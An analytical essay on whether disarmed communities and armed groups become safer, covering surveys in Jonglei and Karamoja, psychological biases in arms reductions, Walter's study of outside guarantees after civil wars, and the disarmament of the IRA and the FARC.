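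Everyone interviewed in Pibor was Murle, while nearly everyone elsewhere was Nuer or Dinka, and Garfield warned that the groups might differ in how they talk about violence as well as in how much of it they suffer. The interviewers in the disarmed counties were local people from the main ethnic group, but those in Pibor were three men from a peace organisation, two of whom were not Murle. Greater violence in the disarmed counties may also have been a reason for disarming them rather than a result, since the SPLA went first to the Lou Nuer partly because they were already clashing with their neighbours.

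Of the people outside Pibor who said that security had become worse, 83 per cent lived in three of the 16 communities there. A single figure for all disarmed areas would not show that the campaign, or something else, had gone badly wrong in particular places.

### The campaign of 2012 and 2013

In December 2011 about 6,000 armed Lou Nuer youths attacked Murle settlements for nearly 12 days and killed an estimated 1,000 people. They were retaliating for Murle raids that had killed up to 1,000 Lou. The government of newly independent South Sudan responded in March 2012 with the first disarmament campaign to cover all of Jonglei. It sent 12,000 soldiers and 3,000 police, who had collected 12,321 firearms by August. The army then stopped most of the disarmament to fight a rebellion led by David Yau Yau in Pibor.

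The government had spoken of disarming everyone at once, but bad roads and too few vehicles made this impossible. *When the weapons are gone*, a report by the UN mission in South Sudan (UNMISS), says that by the campaign's second month soldiers had collected about 10,000 guns from six counties but had not started in Pibor or Akobo. The coordinator of Jonglei's civil society groups told the mission that the army had disarmed people "and left them helpless", while the state governor said that cattle raids had declined; both may have been right, but about different places.

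*The Catch-22 of Security and Civilian Disarmament* (Duke and Rouw, 2013) describes two surveys by a South Sudanese network that works against gun violence. Its monitors questioned people in seven counties in March and April 2012, as the disarmament campaign began. An annex lists 271 respondents, although the text gives 235. About two thirds thought disarmament was a good or very good idea, and only 3 per cent named insecurity as the result they expected.

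For the second survey, in January and February 2013, the monitors asked 302 people in five counties how security had changed since the campaign began. They chose interviewees from women's groups, youth groups and councils of elders, so this was not a random sample either. Fighting kept the monitors out of Pibor. The last column of the table is based on differently worded questions about force, so it gives only a rough comparison.

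| County | People interviewed | Security better | The same | Worse | Use of force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akobo | 62 | 72.6% | 27.4% | 0% | All had seen soldiers beat civilians |
| Bor | 60 | 70.0% | 30.0% | 0% | 97% called the process compulsory |
| Ayod | 61 | 60.0% | 40.0% | 0% | 70% called it forceful |
| Duk | 60 | 55.0% | 40.0% | 5.0% | 95% reported military force, mostly searches |
| Twic East | 59 | 0% | 6.8% | 93.2% | 22% called it forceful |

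Almost everyone in the "better" column said security had improved only a little. Two people, both in Bor, saw a significant improvement. By Duke and Rouw's county figures, about half of the 302 respondents felt safer and nearly a fifth felt less safe. These figures don't support the statement in their conclusion that over 90 per cent of all respondents reported a small improvement.

Almost all the people who felt less safe lived in Twic East, where 55 of the 59 respondents said security had worsened. Yet Twic East had cooperated more than any other county. People there brought their guns to agreed places before the soldiers arrived, as their chiefs had asked. It was also the only county of the five without reports of soldiers harassing unarmed people. But the young men who used to guard the county had lost their guns, and interviewees said cattle raiders from neighbouring communities soon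 took advantage. All the respondents in Twic East named cattle raiding as a continuing threat.

The answers also depended on whom the monitors asked. In Bor, 70 per cent of community respondents felt at least a little safer, but three of the five district administrators thought security had deteriorated and the other two saw no change.

### Suspicion and rearmament

Respondents in 2013 knew that soldiers had also been collecting guns from neighbouring districts, but they doubted that their neighbours had given up everything. When the monitors asked them what would make their district safer, 92.4 per cent said disarming the neighbours, 72.1 per cent said more soldiers, and 64.1 per cent said more police.

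The communities were suspicious of each other. A women's leader in Akobo said that security would come when the government disarmed the Murle of Pibor. A young man in Pibor wanted the government to collect guns from the Lou Nuer and Dinka so that they could not attack Pibor. This is Jervis's security dilemma, between neighbouring communities instead of states.

About 50 respondents (16.9 per cent) had stopped waiting for their neighbours to disarm and wanted their own weapons back. Roughly half of them were from youth groups, most of the rest were elders, and only 8 per cent were women. None of the district administrators agreed with them.

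People had good reason to be suspicious. Hundreds of young men from Pibor, Uror and Akobo had crossed into Ethiopia to keep their guns. Even in Twic East, later searches turned up many weapons that people had kept as a precaution. According to Duke and Rouw, some youths who had lost their guns joined Yau Yau's rebels, who could quickly rearm them.

In July 2013 an estimated 6,000 armed Lou Nuer youths attacked Murle settlements, about as many as in December 2011. Duke and Rouw could not tell whether the attackers had acquired new weapons or had never given up their old ones. This mattered little to the Murle, because either way the Lou had far more guns than a disarmed community should have.

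The attack also makes the survey results from the Lou counties harder to interpret. Akobo had the largest share of people who felt safer, but some of its young men took part in the July attack. Respondents there may have felt safer partly because their community still had guns. If so, their answers are weak evidence of how it feels to be disarmed. The feeling also may not have lasted. The monitors visited Akobo in January, and in February an attack there killed an estimated 89 civilians and 14 soldiers.

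### Karamoja

In 2001, Uganda's government began asking people in Karamoja, a cattle-herding region in the north-east, to surrender their guns. It had received about 8,000 by 2002, but thought this was too few and turned to force. Conciliation Resources' *Karamoja–Turkana* cites regional data showing that livestock raids inside Karamoja rose by some 40 per cent during 2006, while disarmament was under way. The increase came from crime within Karamoja, not from Kenyan raiders, some of whom had kept their guns.

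The Ugandan army did offer some protection from 2006, when herders could bring their cattle at night into enclosures at army bases. But this left their homesteads, where women and old people stayed, without defenders. The cattle also could not go far for grass because they had to return to a base each night. *From Warriors to Mere Chicken Men, and Other Troubles*, a study based on focus groups, reports an estimate that Karamoja lost 70 per cent of its livestock. It attributes the loss to raids, diseases that spread in the crowded enclosures, poor grazing, and sales by desperate families.

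By 2010 the army had disarmed most of the region, and an uneasy peace lasted until about 2019. Conciliation Resources says large raids were rare in the early years partly because there were few cattle left to steal. Thieves turned to undefended homesteads instead. Herders concluded that they could protect their homes and animals only by rearming, and many women supported them. By 2023 armed raiding was widespread again and the army had orders to resume disarmament.

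Researchers asked people in Karamoja about their security several times during these years, but mostly in conversations that do not yield percentages. Saferworld's *Tracking key conflict and security dynamics in Karamoja*, based on research in 2011 and 2012, found that communities in two districts still felt insecure while the government was already claiming success. Many civilians also still had illegal weapons.

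*From Warriors to Mere Chicken Men, and Other Troubles* draws on 30 focus groups held in 2018 and 2019, during the lull, in five of the region's seven districts. People could now reach land that had been too dangerous to farm, but they spoke of floods, failed crops and having to break stones or cut firewood to buy food. They no longer had to fear a raid every night, but they had lost the herds they once relied on to survive droughts. A survey only about attacks would have missed this kind of insecurity.

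The most recent work, *Karamoja* (Long'oli, Ang'elei and colleagues, 2024), comes from the herders themselves. Sixteen local people travelled around the borderlands of Uganda and Kenya asking "how is the peace here?" and collected stories from hundreds of others. The herders' strongest criticism was of the disarmament campaigns, which they said were themselves violent and left people and herds vulnerable. Conciliation Resources commissioned this research and drew on it for its own account, so the two don't independently confirm each other. We can't estimate from these stories what share of disarmed families feel unsafe, though they can explain how a family comes to feel that way.

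### A more favourable result

Newer research from South Sudan suggests the opposite. In 2018 the army disarmed Gogrial East, a county in Warrap State, by surrounding settlements and searching them. *The Aftermath of Disarmament on Community Security in Warrap State, South Sudan* (Mawach and Odhiambo, 2024) reports that people there are now significantly safer at home, in the cattle camps, and at pastures and watering points.

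If this is right, even forced disarmament can leave a community feeling safer. But the sample was only 110 people, most of whom the researchers selected deliberately. It included elders and young herders, but also soldiers, police and politicians, some of whom had carried out the policy they were judging. Mawach and Odhiambo also write that the conflicts eased but did not end, and that many herders had resisted disarmament because they wanted a guarantee of their security first.

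### Coverage, force and protection

The most consistent complaint is that some communities are disarmed while their neighbours are not. The Lou Nuer made it after 2006, officials in Lou areas made it in 2009, and nearly everyone in the 2013 survey wanted the government to disarm their neighbours. Events in Jonglei support the complaint, because raiders there attacked communities that had disarmed first. In Karamoja, however, the rise in raids came from inside the region that the army was disarming, so including every district does not help much if some people in each one keep their guns.

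The use of force does not explain where people felt less safe in the 2013 survey. People were most frightened in Twic East, where most called the process peaceful, while Akobo, where everyone had seen beatings, had the largest share who felt safer. Soldiers still committed rapes and killings during the campaign, and people who have seen soldiers beat their neighbours may be careful about what they tell an interviewer. In Twic East, people handed over their guns expecting the state to protect them and became afraid afterwards.

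Protection fits the county results better. Duke and Rouw name Ayod, Akobo and Bor as the counties where both police and army had a direct presence. All the community respondents who said that security had become worse lived in the other two counties, Duk and Twic East. Duk fits the pattern less well, though, since only three of its 60 respondents felt less safe. With only five counties, the pattern could easily be a coincidence, or raiders may have found Twic East's cattle easier to reach.

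The larger difficulty is that these causes occurred together. A government short of soldiers, vehicles and roads disarmed some communities before others, relied on searches and beatings to find guns, and then could not protect the people it had disarmed. It is hard to tell from a survey of such a campaign how people would have felt if only one of these things had been different.

The timing also makes it harder to tell whether disarmament made people feel safer. The state government counted 3,651 deaths from gun violence in Jonglei in the first five months of 2012, more than in the whole of 2011. After such a peak, some people would probably have felt a little safer by early 2013 even without disarmament. The monitors could also visit only relatively secure areas, so they probably missed many of the people with most to fear. Karamoja's quiet years after 2010 are similarly hard to interpret,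 because raids can also become rare when there are no cattle left to steal.

To isolate the effect of disarmament, researchers would need to interview the same households before and after it, in places that gave up their guns at different times, and keep a separate count of raids. Nobody did this in Jonglei, where the 2012 and 2013 surveys had different questions and different respondents. The surveys show that a community can come to feel much less safe after giving up its guns, even willingly, but not how often this happens or how much of the fear comes from losing the guns rather than from raids that would have happened anyway.

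## How far does the fear match the danger?

People in Twic East said they felt less safe after giving up their guns, and their fear seems justified because, by their account, cattle raiders had already taken advantage. Fear does not always match danger this closely. In December 1981, 76 per cent of Americans told pollsters that nuclear war was likely within a few years, up from 57 per cent six months earlier. The Arms Control Association, which reports the poll, describes a public alarmed by hostile rhetoric between Washington and Moscow. The arsenals can hardly have changed enough in six months to explain the rise. The public could still have been right, because governments on worse terms may be more likely to go to war even if their arsenals stay the same. The fact that no war followed doesn't prove the public wrong, since an event with a one in ten chance usually doesn't happen.

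Several habits of judgement could make a party more reluctant to disarm than the danger warrants.

### Losses and equal gains

Loss aversion is the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Researchers measure it with a coefficient, *λ*, which compares the value *v* that a person attaches to losing an amount *x* with the value of gaining it:

*λ* = −*v*(−*x*) / *v*(*x*).

Someone with a loss-aversion coefficient (*λ*) of 2 needs a prize of about $200 to accept an even chance of losing $100. In *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and put the average at 1.955. The best-known value, 2.25, comes from 25 American graduate students who considered hypothetical gambles. In 2018, Walasek and colleagues reanalysed the original data behind 17 articles and got 1.31, so the estimate depends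 a good deal on the method.

Even a moderate dislike of losses could slow a staged reduction. In Deng and Conitzer's schedule of alternating cuts, a side goes ahead when 3*k*(1 − *δ*) is at least 1, where *k* is the share of its arms that each side keeps at every cut and *δ* is the chance of breakdown after each one. If it counts its own losses *λ* times over, the condition becomes

3*k*(1 − *δ*) ≥ *λ*.

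The table gives the largest cut that each side would then accept.

| Chance of breakdown after each cut | No loss aversion | *λ* = 1.31 | *λ* = 1.955 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 63% | 51% | 28% |
| 0.3 | 52% | 38% | 7% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 13% | None |

These figures are calculations, not findings about disarmament. They also assume that a side counts its own cut as a loss and the rival's reply as a separate gain. If it counts the two as a single exchange, it sees only the net gain and feels no loss. Alternating steps probably make a side more likely to count the loss and the gain separately, because the gain comes later, if at all.

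The evidence on loss aversion comes mostly from settings very different from arms or AI reductions. Of the 185 studies that Brown and colleagues break down in a 2021 working paper version of their analysis, about half used university subjects and 83 per cent involved money. Their categories of subjects include farmers, children and monkeys, but not officials or soldiers. Reluctance that looks like loss aversion may also match the real danger, if each weapon given up matters more than the one before.

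### Offers from a rival

A party may also think less of a proposal because its rival made it. Psychologists call this tendency reactive devaluation, and the usual reference for this finding is Ross (1995), *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution*.

Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" peace proposal*, tested this in a real conflict by showing Israeli Jews a real peace plan written by Israelis. Those who believed it was Palestinian rated it lower than those who believed it came from their own government. People can also devalue proposals from political opponents on their own side. In a further study by the same team, Jewish hawks, though not doves, thought a proposal relatively bad for their people when they believed a dovish Israeli government had made it.

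Grant and colleagues (2022), in *Lingua Franca as a Hidden Barrier to Conflict Resolution*, repeated the test with a plan that included disarmament. Under it, Palestinian security forces would confiscate illegal weapons, and Israel would stop demolishing homes as punishment. The study asked 307 Jewish Israelis to rate how good the plan was for Israel on a scale from 1 to 9. The average was 5.78 when the plan came from an Israeli delegation and 5.09 when the same plan came from a Palestinian one, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Language made a larger difference, with averages of 5.93 for the Hebrew version and 4.86 for the English version. The sample had too many left-wing, secular and educated people to represent Israeli Jews as a whole.

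Another Israeli study found no such effect. For *Preferring balanced vs. advantageous peace agreements* (Malhotra and Ginges, 2010), interviewers telephoned 450 Israelis in 2006 about the Geneva Accords, an unofficial plan for a two-state solution. They asked respondents to imagine that polls showed majorities of Israelis and Palestinians for or against the plan, or that no polls were available. When respondents imagined Palestinian support, 48 per cent said they would vote for the plan, compared with 52 per cent when they imagined Palestinian opposition. That gap is too small to count as an effect. Agreement between the two peoples seemed to matter more. When both took the same view, even if both opposed the plan, 55 per cent of respondents said they would vote for it, compared with 46 per cent otherwise, though this difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

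Malhotra and Ginges explain that people want an agreement that both sides will carry out, and that a side may not comply if it thinks it has a bad deal. This matters especially when nobody will enforce a reduction. A rival's enthusiasm for a disarmament plan may mean the plan favours the rival, but it may also mean the rival intends to comply.

It can be reasonable to suspect a rival's offer. If B proposes equal cuts, B knows how many weapons it has hidden and A does not, so A has some reason to ask why B likes the proposal. But A would be wrong to treat B's approval as proof that the deal is bad for A. Malhotra and Ginges quote a US congressman, Floyd Spence, who made this mistake during the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks with the Soviet Union. He argued that the Russians would accept only a treaty in their own interest and that such a treaty could not be in America's interest, which would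 rule out every treaty the two countries could agree on.

### Motives behind a rival's weapons

Each side knows why it has weapons but can only guess why its rival does. Jervis described a misperception in which A regards its own weapons as defensive and wrongly assumes that B can see this. When B arms anyway, A concludes that B cannot be acting out of fear and must be planning to attack. Jervis added that leaders who don't understand the security dilemma think arming costs only money, so they believe buying more weapons is the safe choice.

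The experimental evidence for this is thinner than for loss aversion. The cautious players in Yoder and Haynes's game were worse at judging their partners, but nearly all of them were students. Governments also decide in groups. In a large experiment by Joshua Kertzer of Harvard University and his co-authors, groups initially rated an adversary's resolve higher than individuals did, then changed their minds less when given new information. If a cabinet behaves the same way, it may give a rival little credit for a series of small cuts. A determined rival isn't necessarily hostile, though, since it may only want to defend itself.

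An obvious remedy is to look at the situation from the rival's side. According to *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, a growing number of scholars and commentators believe leaders who did this would cooperate more. In *Perceiving a Competitor*, a monograph on competition between the United States and China, Abbe (2026) considers the exercise necessary but warns that it can amplify a conflict. She argues that American observers tend to project their own outlook onto Beijing, while Chinese observers' perceptions are asymmetric and adversarial. Someone who already believes a rival is hostile may imagine the rival's view as hostile too.

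No one in these experiments decided what to do with real weapons. The Israeli studies come closest because the respondents lived with the conflict they were judging. But they were members of the public answering questions, and nobody lost any protection by giving a wrong answer.

### Misplaced confidence

Parties can also feel safer than they are, as Russia's leaders did before the 1904 war with Japan. Outsiders are less likely to notice overconfidence than fear, because only frightened parties complain.

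Inspections can produce misplaced confidence. Suppose that A thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that B has a hidden store, and that inspectors would find such a store half the time. If they search and find nothing, the chance falls to

0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7) ≈ 0.18.

A clean inspection should reassure A somewhat, but A would be badly overconfident to treat it as proof that B has no hidden store. Three clean inspections would bring the chance of a hidden store down to about 5 per cent, provided that each had an independent chance of finding it. If B keeps its weapons where inspectors may not go, A will learn nothing new from the fourth and fifth inspections.

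Misplaced confidence can do far more harm than misplaced fear, so a group may be right to refuse a plan that carries a 5 per cent risk of destruction, as in Walter's example. Under such a plan the group would still escape destruction 19 times in 20, so a critic who counted only the outcomes would call its fear exaggerated.

### Fear as a bargaining position

A party that says it feels unsafe may get to keep its weapons, or may receive money or government posts for giving them up. Because saying so requires no sacrifice, a party that is not afraid can say it just as easily.

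A party can also use the language of safety to serve its interests in less obvious ways. In the Strategic Arms Reduction Talks (START) of the 1980s, Washington and Moscow both appealed to "strategic stability" to justify their demands. The term traditionally meant a condition in which neither side gains by striking first. Cameron (2025) argues in *Negotiating Primacy* that the Reagan and Bush administrations kept the phrase but changed its meaning. They sought to limit Soviet advantages, including numbers of weapons, while leaving the United States free to pursue high-technology systems that could destroy Soviet weapons. Moscow defined stability differently, but Cameron concludes that the 1991 treaty followed Washington's definition.

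American officials may still have been sincerely afraid. *The Strategic Concept*, a chapter of the book *America's Cold Warrior*, describes a conversation in which Paul Nitze told Kenneth Dam, a fellow official, that Soviet nuclear superiority was "unquestionably a fact". The Arms Control Association reports that arms control advocates thought such claims dubious. But Nitze was speaking to a colleague, not bargaining with Moscow, so he probably believed what he said. His remark is not conclusive, because officials also exaggerate threats to win arguments inside their own government. A government can also be sincerely afraid and still use its fear to get better terms.

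### Signs of sincere fear

Since words are cheap, an observer can look at what people do, or at what they say when they have nothing to gain.

| Sign | Why it may reveal fear | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Private surveys | People outside the talks have less reason to bargain | Leaders make the decision, and respondents may still hope to influence it |
| Hidden stocks | The party takes a risk to keep its weapons | A party planning an attack hides weapons too |
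| Arms prices | Buyers will pay more for a gun | Confiscation makes guns scarce, and raiders also buy them |
| Spending on substitutes | Walls and guards cost money and are of little use in a raid | Frightened people may be too poor to pay |
| Accepting a remedy | The party disarms once somebody has dealt with its stated fear | A frightened party may doubt the remedy, and a greedy one may want it for other reasons |

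Surveys are most useful when they include both the people who feel the fear and the people who negotiate. In Bor, ordinary respondents and district administrators gave different answers. Researchers can survey policymakers too. Lin and Ralston (2026) asked American policymakers, think tank researchers, academics and the public how threatening they found China and which diplomatic signals might change that.

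Hidden weapons are hard to interpret because the same rifle can defend a farm or attack one. The way a party stores them may help show its intent. Single rifles under the floors of scattered homes suggest self-defense, while several hundred in one depot beside a row of trucks suggest preparation for an attack. But a party planning an attack would also scatter its weapons if it expected a search.

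Sales figures can help explain why gun prices have risen. If fear has increased demand, both prices and sales should rise. If soldiers have taken guns off the market, prices should rise and sales should fall. The cause is harder to identify after a disarmament campaign, because both may be happening and illegal sellers do not publish their sales.

Spending on substitute protection is stronger evidence of real fear when the protection is useful only for defence and the party gives something up to get it. The herders of Karamoja who brought their cattle into army enclosures accepted disease and poor grazing for protection, which suggests real fear if they had a free choice. Such spending is weaker evidence when a party plans a raid, because a wall at home also protects it from retaliation.

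### Testing a stated fear

An observer can learn more from an offer that addresses the exact fear a party has stated, because the party then has to act. Suppose that A and B have 60 weapons each, that an attack is worthwhile at a ratio of 2 to 1, and that A is due to cut to 40. A refuses, saying that B has hidden 25 weapons, which would give B 85 against A's 40, a ratio of about 2.1 to 1.

B could let A's inspectors search any ten places they choose, at a day's notice. By A's own reasoning, it can safely cut to 40 if B has hidden fewer than 20 weapons, so a search thorough enough to rule out 20 or more would remove A's stated reason for refusing. A general promise of goodwill would not, because no one would learn anything from it.

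Suppose a mediator thinks A is equally likely to be afraid or bargaining. The mediator expects a frightened A to accept the search and make the cut 80 per cent of the time, and a bargaining A to do so 30 per cent of the time, perhaps to protect its reputation. If A makes the cut, the chance that its fear was sincere rises to 73 per cent (0.4/0.55). If A still refuses, the chance falls to 22 per cent (0.1/0.45).

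The remedy has to appeal mainly to a party that has the stated fear. If the search would also show A where B's troops are, A might comply 70 per cent of the time even if it were only bargaining. Its compliance would then raise the chance of sincere fear only to 53 per cent, and the mediator would learn almost nothing. The mediator should also judge A by whether it makes the cut, since A gives up very little by agreeing to a search of somebody else's territory. If A accepts the search, finds nothing and then says it is worried about a third party, the mediator should become more suspicious but not certain, because A may have had two fears and mentioned only one.

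The Cold War offers a rough parallel. In November 1981, Reagan announced the "zero option", a proposal to remove all intermediate-range missiles from Europe. Wittner, in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, describes it as one way the administration adapted its policy to the antinuclear mood, so concern about Soviet missiles was not the only possible motive. In 1987 Washington and Moscow signed a treaty abolishing all such missiles. *Geneva to Moscow, 1985–8* describes a backlash among the military in both capitals. Washington could have found a new objection when Moscow agreed to give up its missiles. Its decision to sign suggests that by then it wanted them gone more than it wanted a grievance, but is weaker evidence of what it wanted in 1981.

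A leader can also hold his own military to what it has proposed. In January 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev announced a Soviet plan to abolish nuclear weapons in three stages, beginning with a 50 per cent cut in strategic weapons over five to eight years. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the general staff, had helped draft it. The National Security Archive cites Andrei Grachev, later Gorbachev's spokesman, who thought Gorbachev "trapped" his own military into supporting very deep cuts by accepting this draft. Commanders who had proposed abolishing nuclear weapons could not easily argue that halving them was too dangerous.

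## How did armed groups fare when they disarmed after civil wars?

Walter studied 41 civil wars that ended between 1940 and 1990 and argued that civil wars seldom end in a lasting settlement without an outside guarantor. Her results support this claim, but they are based on only six guarantees and give little information about what later happened to the people who disarmed.

### Walter's 41 wars

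Walter included only wars that caused at least 1,000 battle deaths a year inside recognised borders and in which the national government faced rebels who could resist it effectively. She recorded whether the two sides had negotiated seriously and whether they reached a lasting settlement. She counted a settlement as lasting only if it came from real bargaining, left the opposition intact as a group, and ended the war for at least five years.

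She counted both explicit and implicit guarantees. She called a guarantee weak if the outside state's leader or envoy only made a public promise, moderate if the state sent at least 500 soldiers beforehand, and strong if it sent at least 10,000.

| | Wars | Lasting settlements | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside guarantee | 6 | 6 | 100% |
| No guarantee, all wars | 35 | 2 | 6% |
| No guarantee, only wars with serious negotiations | 11 | 2 | 18% |

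Comparing only the 17 wars with serious negotiations is fairer, because nobody can guarantee a treaty that the two sides never discuss. The correlation between guarantees and settlement is 0.84 across all 41 wars and 0.78 across these 17 (1 would mean that the two always went together). Longer and deadlier wars were more likely to reach talks, but length and death toll made no difference to whether the talks succeeded. A military stalemate did help, with a correlation of 0.49.

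The two settlements without a guarantee were in Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970. Neither country's factions had organised armies of their own to disband. Small bands of armed peasants did the fighting in Colombia, and Yemen's royalists had to bargain with tribal sheikhs for men before each large operation. Walter concluded that these parties could settle because they never had to go through the dangerous period of disarmament.

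Her case histories also show how much the parties cared about protection. Robert Mugabe, one of the guerrilla leaders in what is now Zimbabwe, said he would rather have the army and let Ian Smith's white government hold every seat in parliament than win a majority while Smith kept the army. The guerrillas signed only after Britain agreed to station 1,200 Commonwealth troops, some of them at the camps where the fighters would gather. In Nigeria, the government offered the Ibo people an amnesty and mostly Ibo police in their areas, but they still feared a massacre and refused a ceasefire. No massacre followed when their breakaway state, Biafra, surrendered in 1970.

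### What six guarantees can show

Chance is a poor explanation for Walter's result. If the six guarantees had been assigned at random among the 17 negotiated wars, eight of which ended in settlements, all six would have gone to settled wars only about once in 440 attempts. But with so few cases, classifying a single war differently can change the result substantially.

The correlation between guarantees and successful settlements depends partly on how Chad and Lebanon are classified. Chad's warring factions signed an accord in August 1979, and Guinea, Benin and Congo promised a neutral force to enforce the ceasefire. The force did not arrive on schedule, and the new government collapsed by March 1980. Walter lists Chad as a war without a guarantee, although by her definition a public promise can be enough. If Chad counts as a guarantee that failed, six of seven guarantees succeeded and the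 correlation among the negotiated wars falls to 0.65. Walter counts Lebanon's 1976 settlement as a success backed by 30,000 Syrian troops, but historians usually date the end of the Lebanese civil war to 1990. Counting Lebanon as a failure too would leave five successes out of seven and a correlation of 0.51.

Guarantees still look useful after these changes, but no longer infallible. The coding of Chad matters most to a party deciding whether to disarm, because it records a guarantee that was promised but not kept as no guarantee, which hides the risk that a protector won't turn up.

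The five-year test misses other failures. Sudan's 1972 settlement passed, but civil war returned in 1983. Zimbabwe also counts as a success in Walter's count because the two sides that signed its settlement did not return to war with each other. But the Commonwealth force left in 1980, and from 1983 Mugabe's new government sent troops into Matabeleland, where a rival guerrilla movement had its main support. The troops killed thousands of civilians.

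Outside powers may also prefer to guarantee settlements that would have lasted anyway. Walter answered that the parties treated protection as essential. In Uganda, for example, the two sides agreed in 1985 on how to share political power and command of the army, but Britain and Canada declined to join the proposed peacekeeping force and nobody carried out the accord. Virginia Page Fortna's *Does Peacekeeping Work?* (2008), which also covered later wars, found that peacekeepers tend to go where peace is hardest to keep. If so, simply comparing settlements with and without peacekeepers would understate how much they help. But many peacekeepers are not guarantors, because they have neither the orders nor the weapons to fight for anyone.

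Power-sharing may explain some of the success that Walter attributes to outside guarantees. Caroline Hartzell and Matthew Hoddie (2003) studied 38 negotiated settlements and found that peace lasted longer when the deal divided more kinds of power (political, military, territorial or economic). Walter's cases suggest that power-sharing and guarantees can partly replace each other. Sudan had the weakest guarantee, little more than Emperor Haile Selassie's word, but the south got its own regional government and half the places in the army's southern command. Lebanon's 1958 agreement arranged little more than a cabinet of four, but 14,000 American troops backed it. Walter still thought that even the most detailed political deal needed some outside guarantee.

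Monica Duffy Toft, in *Securing the Peace* (2010), placed more emphasis on reforming the army and police. She found that negotiated settlements broke down more often than outright victories, and argued that too many settlements rewarded cooperation without threatening real harm to parties that cheated. A reformed national army can provide that threat after foreign troops have left. Toft's argument fits Zimbabwe better than Walter's theory, since the danger to Matabeleland came from the new state's own forces.

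Walter also reported that demands to disarm made the parties more afraid, because they knew their enemies could hide weapons or buy new ones. Letting each side keep weapons that the other could see made both feel safer and more willing to carry out the treaty.

### Disarmament programmes

Since the late 1980s, the United Nations and the World Bank have supported many programmes that collect fighters' weapons, disband their units and help them into civilian life. In *Disarmament, Demobilization, and Reintegration Programs*, Schulhofer-Wohl and Sambanis (2010) counted such programmes in 51 civil wars and reviewed the research on them. They found that no study had isolated the effect of a programme on peace. Evaluators often called a programme successful if the organisers had carried it out and the war did not resume, even though peace might have lasted without the programme.

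Evidence about individual fighters had the same weakness. In Eritrea, demobilised soldiers had an employment rate 10 per cent higher than that of other people in their communities. But the evaluators did not compare them with former soldiers who had stayed out of the programme, so soldiers may have been better at finding work with or without it.

Schulhofer-Wohl and Sambanis also questioned whether disarmament has to come first. After Tajikistan's civil war, fighters handed over only about 36 per cent of their personal weapons, and the new security forces absorbed most opposition units whole. The opposition's commanders felt secure enough to trust the peace process. Collecting weapons made things worse in Haiti, where a programme bought broken guns and criminals seem to have spent the money on better ones. Schulhofer-Wohl and Sambanis also warned that fighters may not trust the UN to protect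 them just because it offers to. Berdal (1996), in *Disarmament and Demobilisation After Civil Wars*, had already objected to treating disarmament as an administrative task, because suspicion and conflicts of interest persist after the parties sign a treaty.

Later studies had better comparison groups. In Burundi, a delay in part of the programme allowed Michael Gilligan, Eric Mvukiyehe and Cyrus Samii (2013) to compare former rebels who had received help with others still waiting for it. The help reduced poverty considerably but did not make the former rebels more satisfied with the peace process. Christopher Blattman and Jeannie Annan (2016) studied a programme that offered former fighters in Liberia farm training and supplies. The men who took part did less illegal work and showed less interest in fighting as mercenaries in a nearby war, especially if they were still expecting a payment.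 Both studies suggest that a programme can change how former fighters earn a living, but neither tested whether it made them safe from attack.

### Northern Ireland

The Good Friday Agreement of April 1998 called on Northern Ireland's parties to use their influence to get the paramilitary groups to disarm within two years. The Irish Republican Army (IRA), the largest republican group, took more than seven years. In 2000, it began by letting two foreign statesmen, Martti Ahtisaari and Cyril Ramaphosa, inspect some of its arms dumps and return to check that nobody had used the weapons.

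The IRA put weapons out of use in four steps, in 2001, 2002, 2003 and September 2005. An independent commission under a Canadian general, John de Chastelain, oversaw each step and compared the total with British and Irish security services' estimates of the IRA's arsenal. Two clergymen also witnessed the last step. The commission did not publish a list of the weapons, and the IRA refused to allow photographs, which unionist leaders had demanded.

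The main loyalist groups, the IRA's paramilitary opponents, finished disarming only in 2009 and 2010. For almost four years, loyalists still had weapons while Catholic districts had neither an IRA arsenal nor foreign troops to protect them. These districts depended on a reformed police force and on a British government that had been a party to the conflict. The feared attacks did not happen, and political killings fell to a handful a year. The British army ended its long operation in 2007, the same year the IRA's political allies, Sinn Féin, entered government with their main unionist opponents.

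Northern Ireland's peace process succeeded without a guarantee, but it is not a hard test of Walter's theory. The conflict killed nearly 500 people in 1972, its worst year, which is too few for Walter to count it as a civil war. The British state was always far stronger than the IRA and had no wish to destroy the people the IRA claimed to defend. The IRA also kept most of its weapons while prisoners were released and the police were reformed, so it could see the other side keep several promises before it disarmed.

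### Colombia

The Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a guerrilla army that had fought the state for half a century, disarmed much faster. It signed a peace agreement on 24 November 2016. *Defensoría advierte que casi 500 firmantes han sido asesinados desde el Acuerdo* (Alzate, 2026) reports that 13,609 fighters gave up their weapons. They gathered in camps and handed their personal weapons to unarmed UN observers in three batches, finishing in June 2017. The UN collected nearly 9,000 weapons, including those from hidden stores.

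A UN mission still operates in Colombia, where it has been verifying former fighters' return to civilian life, their security guarantees and land reform (United Nations, 2026). The mission reports on the former fighters' safety, but the Colombian state is responsible for protecting them.

Blu Radio's *ONU pide fortalecer la implementación del acuerdo de paz* (2026) reports that the mission had counted 501 killings of former fighters by 26 September 2026. Thirteen of these were in 2026, including six in August, and attempted killings had risen to 15 from five in 2025. Two Colombian counts are slightly higher. The Ombudsman's Office put the total at 521 in November 2026, and a legal defence group for former fighters counted 512 up to the end of August. Blu Radio's *Más de 500 firmantes de paz han sido asesinados en Colombia* (2026) reports that 278 of those 512 killings took place between 2018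 and 2022, under President Iván Duque.

By the UN's figures, about one in 27 of the people who disarmed has since been killed. That is roughly 370 killings per 100,000 former fighters a year, about 15 times Colombia's homicide rate of 24.8 in 2017. This comparison exaggerates the effect of having been in the FARC, because the national rate includes children and people in quiet cities, and 2017 was the safest year in three decades. Comparing the former fighters with other adults in the same rural districts would be fairer, but even that would not show whether they would have been safer if they had gone on fighting.

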